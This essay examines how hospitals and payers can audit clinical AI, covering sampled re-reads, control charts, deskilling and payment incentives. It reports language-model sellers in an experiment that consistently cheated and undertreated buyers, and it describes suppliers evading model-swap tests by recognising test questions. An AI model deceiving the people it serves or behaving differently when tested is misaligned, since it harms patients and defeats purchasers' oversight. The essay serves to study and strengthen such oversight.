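For decisions that a human makes with AI advice, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes showing the AI's recommendation for a random selection of cases and hiding it for the rest. In diagnosis, for example, two such groups of equal size would contain about the same number of ill people. Nobody knows that number, but each extra ill person doctors find in one group is one fewer they miss there. The difference in misses between the groups can therefore be estimated, even though the number of misses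 in each is unknown.

The method needs many more people than counting misses directly would. At the rates in the example, doctors would find 9.0 cases per 1,000 people without the AI, and 8.5 with it if using it made them as inaccurate as the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 540,000 people in each group, seven times the 78,000 they would need if they could count the misses. Most of the extra people are needed because the groups will differ by chance in how many ill people they contain.

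The design can only give a range for how the AI would perform alone. If the AI would flag 2,000 people whom the doctors left untested, anywhere from none to all of them might be ill. D'Amour shows that the width of the range depends on how many such cases there are, and that using both groups of the trial together narrows it. A hospital can narrow it further by testing some of the 2,000.

### Re-reading a random sample of cleared cases

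The most direct remedy is to have experts re-read a random sample of the cases that the AI cleared. A 10% sample of the 95,000 cleared cases is 9,500 cases, which would contain about 15 misses, compared with about ten if the AI were as good as the expert.

A gap of five could easily be luck, since an expert-level AI with ten expected misses would have 15 or more about one year in twelve. If the purchaser investigated whenever the sample contained 16 or more misses, it would wrongly suspect an expert-level AI about 5% of the time and catch the worse AI only 43% of the time. Catching it 80% of the time would take about 27,000 re-reads. If the AI's savings came entirely from reading time, those re-reads would use up more than a quarter of them.

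A small audit that finds no serious errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest plausible rate after a clean audit, roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 250 clean reviews (the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot), the true rate could still be about 12 per 1,000, eight times the AI's miss rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above 1.5 per 1,000 would take 2,000 clean reviews, and even an expert who missed one case in 1,000 would have only about a 14% chance of getting through that many without a miss.

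The arithmetic assumes that the re-readers catch every miss in the sample, but they will overlook some, especially if they know that the AI has cleared every case and that almost all are healthy. The purchaser can mix in cases the AI flagged, hide its decisions, and add planted cases to measure how often the re-readers go wrong. If they catch 80% of the planted cases and find 12 misses among the real ones, the sample probably contained about 15.

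Re-reading a file also can't reveal information that was never in it. An expert checking a skin photograph or a mammogram sees everything the software saw and perhaps more, but to check a prescription renewal, the reviewer would have to telephone some patients or offer them a blood test. This costs far more per case, but a small sample of complete checks may be more useful than a large sample of checks based on summaries.

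### Looking harder at doubtful cases

Many AI systems give each case a score, and cleared cases that score just below the cut-off are more likely to be misses than other cleared cases. A purchaser can re-read more of these doubtful cases and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the 9,500 most doubtful cleared cases contain 120 of the 150 misses. The table shows the same 9,500 re-reads divided between this group and the other cleared cases.

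| | Cleared cases | Re-read | Misses expected in re-read | Each miss counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 9,500 | 3,800 | 48 | 2.5 | 120 |
| Confident | 85,500 | 5,700 | 2 | 15 | 30 |

The weight is the number of cleared cases that each re-read case represents. Experts re-read two in five of the doubtful cases, so each miss they find there counts as 2.5 misses. They re-read one in 15 of the confident cases, so each miss there counts as 15. Without the weights, a manager who saw 50 misses in a tenth of the cases would multiply by ten and wrongly conclude that there were 500 in all.

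In this example, the weighted sample is as precise as a random sample of 19,000 but takes half the work. It would catch the worse AI about two-thirds of the time, compared with 43% for a random sample the same size as the weighted one. The advantage shrinks if the AI's scores are poor at separating likely misses from the rest.

Re-reading only the doubtful cases, where nearly all the misses turn up, would leave the AI's confident errors out of the audit, and these may include whole types of tumour that it fails to recognise. The two confident misses in the table are the only sign of such errors, and the estimated total is fragile, because finding none or four would shift it by 30. A purchaser can also oversample cases for reasons unrelated to the AI's score, for example because the patient came back within three months or belongs to a group for whom the tool's accuracy is less certain.

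### Charts that add up small excesses

A purchaser who judges each annual audit by itself loses information, because three slightly bad years in a row are much stronger evidence of quality loss than one. Control charts that keep a running total, which manufacturers developed to monitor production lines, let small excesses in errors add up from year to year.

One common chart keeps a running score of the misses experts find when they re-read cleared cases. Suppose they re-read about 790 cases a month, which would contain 0.83 misses on average if the AI matched the expert. Each miss they find adds 0.41 to the score, and each month subtracts 0.42. The chart is designed to detect a 50% increase in misses, so 0.41 is the natural logarithm of 1.5, and 0.42 is the number of extra misses that such an increase would bring each month. The score never goes below zero, so a good period can't hide a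 later decline.

If the AI matches the expert, the score gains about 0.34 a month and loses 0.42, so it stays near zero. If the AI misses 50% more, the score gains 0.51 and drifts upwards. The purchaser investigates when it crosses a line, and the position of that line sets both the delay and the number of false alarms. These are approximate figures:

| Alarm line | Average delay in detecting the worse AI | Extra misses meanwhile | Average time between false alarms |
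|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Two years | 100 | 20 years |
| 1.5 | Nine months | 40 | Two and a half years |

A false alarm every two and a half years is tolerable for one service. If 30 services each ran such a chart, there would be about 12 false alarms a year, and managers might start to ignore the alarms. Doubling the number of re-reads halves the delay in detecting a real decline, but it also doubles the frequency of false alarms if the alarm line stays the same.

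Applied to existing records, these charts could have given early warning of two British scandals. The public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients over more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a running chart of this kind to the deaths in both cases. The chart would have raised an alarm about Shipman in the mid-1980s and about Bristol well before the operations stopped.

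The method looks slightly better in hindsight because the researchers knew which doctor and which hospital to examine. Someone monitoring every family doctor in the country would have had to investigate many innocent ones who had older patients or worked in a nursing home. The charts reduce this problem by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk for that kind of patient. A purchaser of AI needs the same adjustment. If a cheap service attracts 100,000 healthy newcomers, as in the earlier example, a chart still based on one miss per 1,000 people will put the expected number of misses at 200 instead of 100, and the AI's 150 misses will keep the score near zero.

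The more important difference is that deaths are certified, whereas a missed melanoma goes unrecorded until much later. In Shipman's case the evidence was already in official files, but nobody had added it up. A purchaser of AI has to pay for cases to be re-read before it has any data to chart.

### When the supplier changes the model

Anyone relying on a chart that takes two years to raise an alarm is assuming that the system it monitors will stay the same for that long. AI suppliers may change their products several times in that period, sometimes unintentionally.

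Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three separate faults in the company's computing infrastructure lowered the quality of answers from its Claude language models in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected fewer than 1% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change at the end of August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

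Users complained about the decline in quality before Anthropic understood its cause. Anthropic's tests had not detected it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic said it would run more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service.

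The company knew which model it meant to serve and had good reason to find the fault, yet the decline lasted for weeks. A hospital that buys a service built on such a model has less information and may never hear about the problem. Its patients are also less likely than programmers to notice a bad answer.

A hospital can submit the same few hundred old scans every night as a cheap way to detect changes in software that scores images. The same version with the same settings should return the same scores, so any difference shows that something has changed. Language models are harder to check because they can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so the purchaser has to compare the whole pattern of answers.

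*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a commercial service is running the model it claims to offer. The test sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers to each prompt, it typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that did not match the original. Suppliers can have innocent reasons for this, such as compressing the model so that it runs faster.

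A supplier that wants to hide a model swap can make detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested detection methods against suppliers that replace only some requests, or that recognise test questions and send those to the better model. Methods that rely on the text of the answers were poor at detecting subtle or evasive changes. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but many suppliers don't reveal them. The paper also considers secure hardware that can certify which program is running, which needs the supplier's cooperation. A purchaser can ask for this certification in the contract, along with notice of every new version.

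All these tests detect that a model has changed, but the new model may be better. After a change, the purchaser has to run its planted cases again and restart its chart, because the earlier misses came from the old version. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, no version will be in use long enough for a chart that needs nine months to detect a decline. The purchaser can still carry the score across versions to monitor the service as a whole, but it will not know which version caused a decline.

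### When the human comparison weakens

Every check described so far relies on experts who are as good as they were before the AI arrived. The best-known evidence that experts may lose skill comes from four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, began using software to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

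Researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 (could be chance) |
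| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not fall, but there were so few of them that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

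A drop of a fifth in three months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could be responsible. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but its patients were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The researchers still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

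Workload changed much more. The centres performed 795 of the colonoscopies analysed in the three months before and 1,382 in the three months after, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have withdrawn the instrument faster and seen less. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report withdrawal times and included too few procedures to analyse each doctor separately. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to a day without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London urged similar caution in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reports that the colonoscopy study has since received a corrigendum and that other researchers have disputed in print that AI caused the fall.

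Loss of skill is still plausible. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly without them. But at least one group that followed endoscopists using detection software for longer found no sign of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal, which seems right. The evidence is enough to justify measuring the experts' skill but too limited to predict how far it will fall.

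If the effect is real, it also distorts trials of AI. If doctors using the software find adenomas in 30% of patients, for example, the gain is 1.6 points over the 28.4% that the Polish doctors found before the software arrived, but 7.6 points over the 22.4% they later found without it. The larger gain is close to the average of 8.1 points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. A trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI could therefore overstate the software's benefit, because using it may make them worse at working without it. Zhou considers this hard to judge without knowing whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had already used AI.

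### Measuring the experts before they leave

The same effect can make an audit misleading. Suppose skilled re-readers catch 90% of the misses in a sample. In the 9,500 re-reads from the earlier example, they would find 13 or 14 of the AI's 15 misses, compared with nine if the AI were as good as the expert. If the re-readers' detection rate fell by a fifth, as in Poland, they would find only about 11. Most of the excess over nine would disappear, and a manager comparing this audit with the previous year's would wrongly conclude that the software had improved.

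A purchaser therefore needs to measure its experts while they still do the work. The most useful step is to re-read a random sample of the cases the experts cleared, in the same way as it will later re-read the AI's. The sample must be large. If 9,500 re-reads of the experts' cases find ten misses and 9,500 of the AI's find 15, the difference of five has a margin of error of about ten. The purchaser can add to this baseline later if it keeps the images, the experts' decisions and enough information to follow the patients. Screening services can also use records of interval cancers from before the switch as a baseline.

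Some services already have a baseline for quality. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes Norway's national endoscopy registry, Gastronet, which uses the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres as a convenient stand-in for the adenoma detection rate. Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tracks each doctor's detection rate. When it tried detection software for three months, the rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital did not keep the software. Without its own figures, it might have relied on published trials, which mostly report a benefit.

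A baseline from before the switch goes out of date as patients change, so the purchaser also needs to keep some experts working. It can send a random 5% of cases to experts who do not see the AI's answer. This provides a current comparison, keeps a few experts in practice and supplies the re-readers that the audit needs. But 5% of the cases can fully occupy only about 5% of the experts, and the rest will leave or do other work.

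Bauer argues that the amount of practice people need goes up as AI improves. In Bauer's model, experts learn only from the cases in which the AI fails, and they lose skill on cases that they merely approve. The share of cases they must work through to keep their skill constant is

*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how quickly people learn from its failures and *γ* is how quickly they forget. When the AI fails less often, *π* falls and *h* rises. With Bauer's values, radiologists would need to work through 92% of cases and software developers 75%, which would remove most of the saving.

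The assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures seems too strong. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and later hears the biopsy result learns something even if the AI would have been right. Planted cases can also give reviewers practice on rare errors before real ones occur. Bauer chose the values to illustrate the model, so the percentages aren't a guide to staffing levels. The direction of the effect is still believable, because a reviewer who sees one error a year has little chance to get better at spotting errors.

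### How rarely anyone checks

Published accounts of clinical AI describe little monitoring of systems in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in developing and testing the system, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing it after launch. The sample is small, and hospitals may monitor systems without publishing an account of it. Automatic checks of the software's performance may also have continued without clinicians.

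The guidance that hospitals and developers follow has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating software that supports clinical decisions. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in monitoring products already on the market.

Monitoring matters more because few products have had a proper trial beforehand. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Some devices don't need such a trial because they only sharpen an image or measure an organ, but for nearly all the others, the first evidence of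 how they affect patients will have to come from ordinary use.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one NHS trust studied cases in which its clinicians and a fracture-detection system disagreed, then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects. Disagreements are a sensible place to start because they are easy to find, but they don't include fractures that both the clinician and the software missed.

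Hospitals that want to do more have little tested advice to follow. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers no longer need to argue for monitoring and should work out how to do it. It lists several unanswered questions, including which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when the true answers arrive late or for only a few cases. A hospital that starts re-reading scans the software has cleared will have to decide for itself how many misses should make it switch the software off.

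## How payment and the choice of evaluator affect what is found

A hospital that pays experts to re-read scans cleared by its software is looking for faults in a contract that may already have saved it money. Whether anyone checks, and how thoroughly, depends on who pays for the work, who pays for the checking, and what each would lose from a bad result.

### Which rules keep a better-informed seller honest

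*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports on laboratory markets in which 936 people played buyers and sellers of an expert service. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller knew which. The seller could provide a treatment that cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, or one that cost 6 and solved both kinds. A buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked and nothing if it didn't, but could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

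A seller who charges 8 for the expensive treatment makes a profit of 2 by providing it and 6 by secretly providing the cheap one. If every buyer received the right treatment, buyer and seller together would gain 6 on average (10 minus an average cost of 4). If sellers always provided the cheap treatment, half the problems would go unsolved and the average joint gain would fall to 3.

The researchers varied the rules between markets. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment provided. Some markets let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and some let them choose between competing sellers. In theory either liability or verifiability can keep sellers honest, but in the experiment liability greatly increased the gains from trade, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Reputation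 made little difference. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

Buyers of AI can compare prices and ask other customers, but they cannot get the strict liability used in laboratory experiments, where the rules prevented sellers from leaving a big problem untreated.

Erlei used the same costs and rewards in one-off markets where language models could be the sellers. When models played both sides without liability, no sales took place, because the selling models asked high prices and consistently chose to cheat, and the buying models stayed away. Human buyers also avoided AI sellers unless the sellers were liable. The joint gains were lower than in human markets, but AI sellers earned more than human ones, at the buyers' expense. In a version where buyers could verify the treatment and the models had data from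 earlier human markets, the models set sensible prices, attracted more buyers and then undertreated them on a large scale.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to a language model and, in some markets, choose its goal. Most used the model. By far the most popular goals were to maximise everyone's combined gains and to maximise the seller's own profit. When buyers could see the goals, they favoured sellers who had chosen combined gains, and these markets did better than purely human ones even without liability. The improvement disappeared when sellers could hide the goal.

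A purchaser could therefore benefit from a right to inspect an AI system's instructions, since no one can inspect a human expert's motives in the same way. But unlike Erlei's sellers, a real system can miss a melanoma even when its instructions are good, and a supplier may change the underlying model without changing the instructions.

### How Medicare pays firms that screen treatment

Sometimes the purchaser creates the bad incentive. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The programme expands prior authorisation, in which a doctor seeks approval before giving a treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction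 (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest such expansions in the history of traditional Medicare.

Doctors who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators, first send a request, which a private firm screens with the help of AI. A doctor may instead treat the patient and send the bill, and the firm then reviews the case before Medicare pays. A miss here is a treatment that the patient needed and the firm refused.

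Medicare pays its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR firms a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each denial that stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending when patients in that area receive the treatment. The discount removes savings that the ordinary contractors were already making. The multiplier depends on a quality score and can be 100%, 95% or 90%. The table uses an invented benchmark of $5,000 and a discount of 10%.

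| Firm's quality score | Pay for an approval | Pay for a denial that stands |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | $0 | $1,125.00 |
| 60 to 84 | $0 | $1,068.75 |
| Below 60 | $0 | $1,012.50 |

A firm with the worst possible score loses $112.50 per denial, and it could recover all of it by denying 11% more requests. An approval earns nothing, although the firm pays for the review.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against this. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits the firms' decisions. A firm can earn only one payment for each patient's treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of every review. It earns nothing if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds, and CMS takes the payment back if a later appeal succeeds. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a firm from the programme, which is a much stronger threat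 than a 10% reduction.

The safeguards still rely heavily on the firms. The clinicians who confirm denials work for them, and the firms submit data that CMS uses to score their quality. Doctors with at least ten requests and a 90% approval rate can earn an exemption from review, which sensibly rewards careful ordering. But a doctor with exactly ten requests qualifies with one denial and not with two, so a firm deciding whether to issue the second denial loses a source of income if it approves the request instead.

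### What the denials show

CMS has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards overtreatment much as WISeR's formula rewards refusal. The firms must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) reported that some private insurers with similar technology could approve clear-cut requests almost instantly.

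Doctors in the six states have since provided fewer of the targeted treatments. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared these states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted treatments by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. But the number of treatments doesn't show whether the patients who went without an injection needed one.

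The saving may also be smaller than these percentages suggest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, because the treatments account for little of Medicare's spending. Most of the growth in spending on them came from rising prices for skin substitutes, which prior authorisation does not control.

Critics object to the payment formula and to delays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records, which show that two firms denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved (EFF, 2026). *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive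 within about two.

Hanson also describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six firms. CMS told Virtix it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". It told Genzeon, the New Jersey firm, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

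These records document delays well, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. Virtix may have refused many requests because many were unjustified, since CMS chose treatments it considered prone to waste. A firm may also deny a request over a technical error in the paperwork. Approval rates can also be misleading, because Innovaccer, the Ohio firm, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If it did, a high approval rate in Ohio would not reflect the quality of its AI.

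### Why appeals reveal few wrong denials

Successful appeals give an incomplete count of errors, though WISeR uses them to take payments back. Before treatment, a doctor who disagrees with a denial can only resubmit the request or ask to speak to a clinician at the firm. To make a formal appeal, the doctor must first treat the patient, send the bill and have Medicare refuse it. Appeals therefore leave out patients whose doctors give up or who cannot risk having to pay.

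Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many people choose in place of traditional Medicare, show how much this can matter. A June 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) cites a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that patients and doctors appealed only 1% of denials between 2014 and 2016, and that the plans reversed 75% of the appealed denials.

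| Per 100,000 denials | Number |
|---|---|
| Never appealed | 99,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 250 |
| Appealed and reversed | 750 |

A plan that counts only reversals as errors would estimate its error rate at 0.75%, while a critic who assumes that the appealed denials were typical would estimate it at 75%. Both figures are probably far from the true rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document, so the first reviewer may not have made a mistake.

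The inspector general got a better estimate of wrong denials in 2022 by having experts review a random sample of 250 refused requests for treatment, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 13,000 of the denials in the table would be wrong, about 17 times the number that appeals reversed. This comparison is rough because the two reports cover different years and the earlier one includes refused bills as well as refused requests.

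If a WISeR firm's denials followed this pattern at $1,125 each, it would lose about $840,000 on the 750 successful appeals and keep about $13.8 million from the other 12,250 wrong denials. WISeR should correct more wrong denials than this, since resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. Still, the firm would have little financial reason to avoid the mistakes that remained.

Reviewing a random sample costs much less here than it did for cleared scans, which needed about 27,000 re-reads. If 13% of denials are wrong, a random sample of 250 files can estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. CMS could commission such a review every quarter and publish the result for each firm.

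### Cost-cutting in nursing homes

A payment rule can also reduce quality when no software is involved. Medicare pays nursing homes a set daily rate for short stays, so an owner who employs fewer nurses keeps the money saved, as the contractor does in Hart and colleagues' theory. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, try to make them more profitable and usually sell them within several years.

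Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used Medicare records to study short-stay patients in American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. Their main outcome was death during the stay or in the 90 days after it. These homes admitted lower-risk patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made their care look better than it was.

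The researchers therefore compared patients by how much nearer they lived to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm than to any other. People tend to choose a nearby home, and whether the closest one belongs to a private equity firm probably has little to do with how ill they are. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised deaths by about 11%. At a hypothetical rate of 15 deaths per 100 patients, that would be roughly one extra death for every 60 patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which makes the result more believable.

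The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it averages over many owners, some of whom may have run good homes. It is still strong evidence that a purchaser can keep paying while an important part of quality falls. The estimate was possible only because Medicare learns of nearly every death, whoever owns the home.

### Evaluators with something to lose

Gupta and colleagues worked from government records, so they did not need the owners' cooperation. Many evaluations of AI, however, depend on someone with a stake in the result.

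Suppliers have an obvious interest in favourable results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies and found that industry-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. The sponsored studies were not clearly worse in design by the usual checks, so sponsors may gain more from the choice of question, comparison and outcome than from any visible flaw. Doctronic's early results in Utah carry the same risk because the company's own physicians judged its AI.

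Purchasers are a less obvious case, because people expect them to protect themselves. A manager who has reported a saving to the board will have to explain any audit finding that cancels it. CMS designed WISeR, launched it on schedule despite warnings about inadequate preparation, and now audits the firms it hired. Its letters show that it challenged them, but the public learned of the letters only because EFF sued. EFF criticises the programme, so its selection of complaints needs the same caution, though it published the records so that others could check them.

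Professions defend their work too. The AMA publicised the Hattiesburg Clinic figures, in which doctors' patients cost less. In 2026 it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Doctors would lose income if purchasers handed more of their tasks to software, but they are also well placed to know where software fails. Mundinger, a nursing dean, had the opposite interest in her trial, and some of the best criticism of it came from a doctor.

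Discarding every study by an interested party would be a mistake, because hardly anyone else has both the data and the motive to look for quality loss. A better test is whether the study could have produced a bad result and whether the evaluator could have hidden it. MASAI passes this test because a cancer registry supplied the most important count.

### Liability when few errors can be proved

Liability had the largest effect in the laboratory, but in practice somebody has to prove the failure. If the patient's loss is *v* and the chance of proving a failure is *θ*, the supplier must owe *v* ÷ *θ* for each proven failure to cover the full harm on average, as Bauer sets out in *Three Ceilings*. For example, if a missed cancer does £200,000 of harm and patients can prove one miss in ten, the supplier would have to owe £2 million for each proven miss.

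Courts may not enforce a promise to pay that much. According to Bauer, US courts generally enforce agreed damages only when they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, while English courts allow more if the buyer has a legitimate interest in the promise being kept. The supplier may also lack the money. Since January 2026, new standard clauses have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from liability cover, which leaves suppliers to pay more of any damages from their own assets.

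The sum becomes more realistic when misses are easier to prove. If stored records and regular re-reading let the purchaser prove half of the misses, the supplier would need to owe £400,000 for each one proved. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer argues that where the law limits damages, suppliers should invest in logs and audit trails that make failures provable. The results are theoretical and use illustrative values, and Bauer sells compliance advice, but the arithmetic does not depend on either.

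A separate dispute concerns who should pay when AI harms patients. In October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses. In November, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on doctors' efforts to gain protection from liability for AI errors.

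Doctors have a fair argument against liability when they have to sign hundreds of recommendations from a system they cannot inspect. The developer chose the training data and often the threshold, and the hospital decided how many minutes a doctor would have for each case. Making the doctor pay would leave the two parties with the most control free to repeat the mistake. But a doctor with complete protection would have less reason to look carefully, and the AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from that protection. It seems better to assign liability according to control, so that the developer pays for a defect in the model, the hospital for inadequate review, and the doctor for ignoring a warning that a careful colleague would have noticed.

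### Paying later

A purchaser that holds back part of the fee does not have to sue to recover it or worry that the supplier will run out of money. WISeR holds it back for at least 120 days after each quarter. That is long enough to see whether a resubmitted request succeeds, but most harm from a refused or missed diagnosis takes far longer to appear.

A screening service could withhold a fifth of its AI supplier's fee for two years and release it only if few enough missed cancers have been found. In the example of 100,000 cases, an expert-level AI misses 100 people with cancer and the worse AI misses 150. If a quarter of the misses are found within two years, the service would expect to count 25 for the expert-level AI and about 37 for the worse one. If it kept the money whenever it counted 34 or more, it would wrongly penalise the supplier of the expert-level AI about 5% of the time and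 penalise the supplier of the worse AI about 75% of the time. A small clinic has too few cases to use such a rule.

Evidence on small payments for quality is discouraging. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 US hospitals that could gain or lose 1–2% of certain Medicare payments with 3,363 hospitals that had no such incentive. The incentive depended largely on whether hospitals followed recommended steps in care. Over six years, deaths within 30 days fell no faster in the hospitals with the incentive.

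Withholding a large payment would give the supplier a stronger incentive, but also a reason to seek easier patients, as the private equity homes ended up with healthier ones. The purchaser would need to adjust for case mix and control which cases the software receives. Small suppliers may not survive a two-year wait for the money, and others will raise their prices to cover it.

### Independent auditors and published protocols

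There is better evidence for changing who pays an evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

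For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by chance, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added pay for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, and a smokestack reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a patient. But the drop in pollution suggests that honest audits can change behaviour as well as records. Hospitals could copy the arrangement by paying into a shared fund that chooses the evaluators for AI products. The fund would pay evaluators a fixed fee and have a second team re-read some of their cases.

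A published protocol limits a different kind of discretion, because it commits researchers to their main outcome and analysis before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large US trials aimed at preventing or treating heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

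For substitution, the protocol also has to set the non-inferiority margin and the number of patients. It should specify the software version and what happens if the supplier updates it during the study.

Neither remedy helps if the outcome is wrong, as it would be in an independent, registered trial of patient satisfaction.
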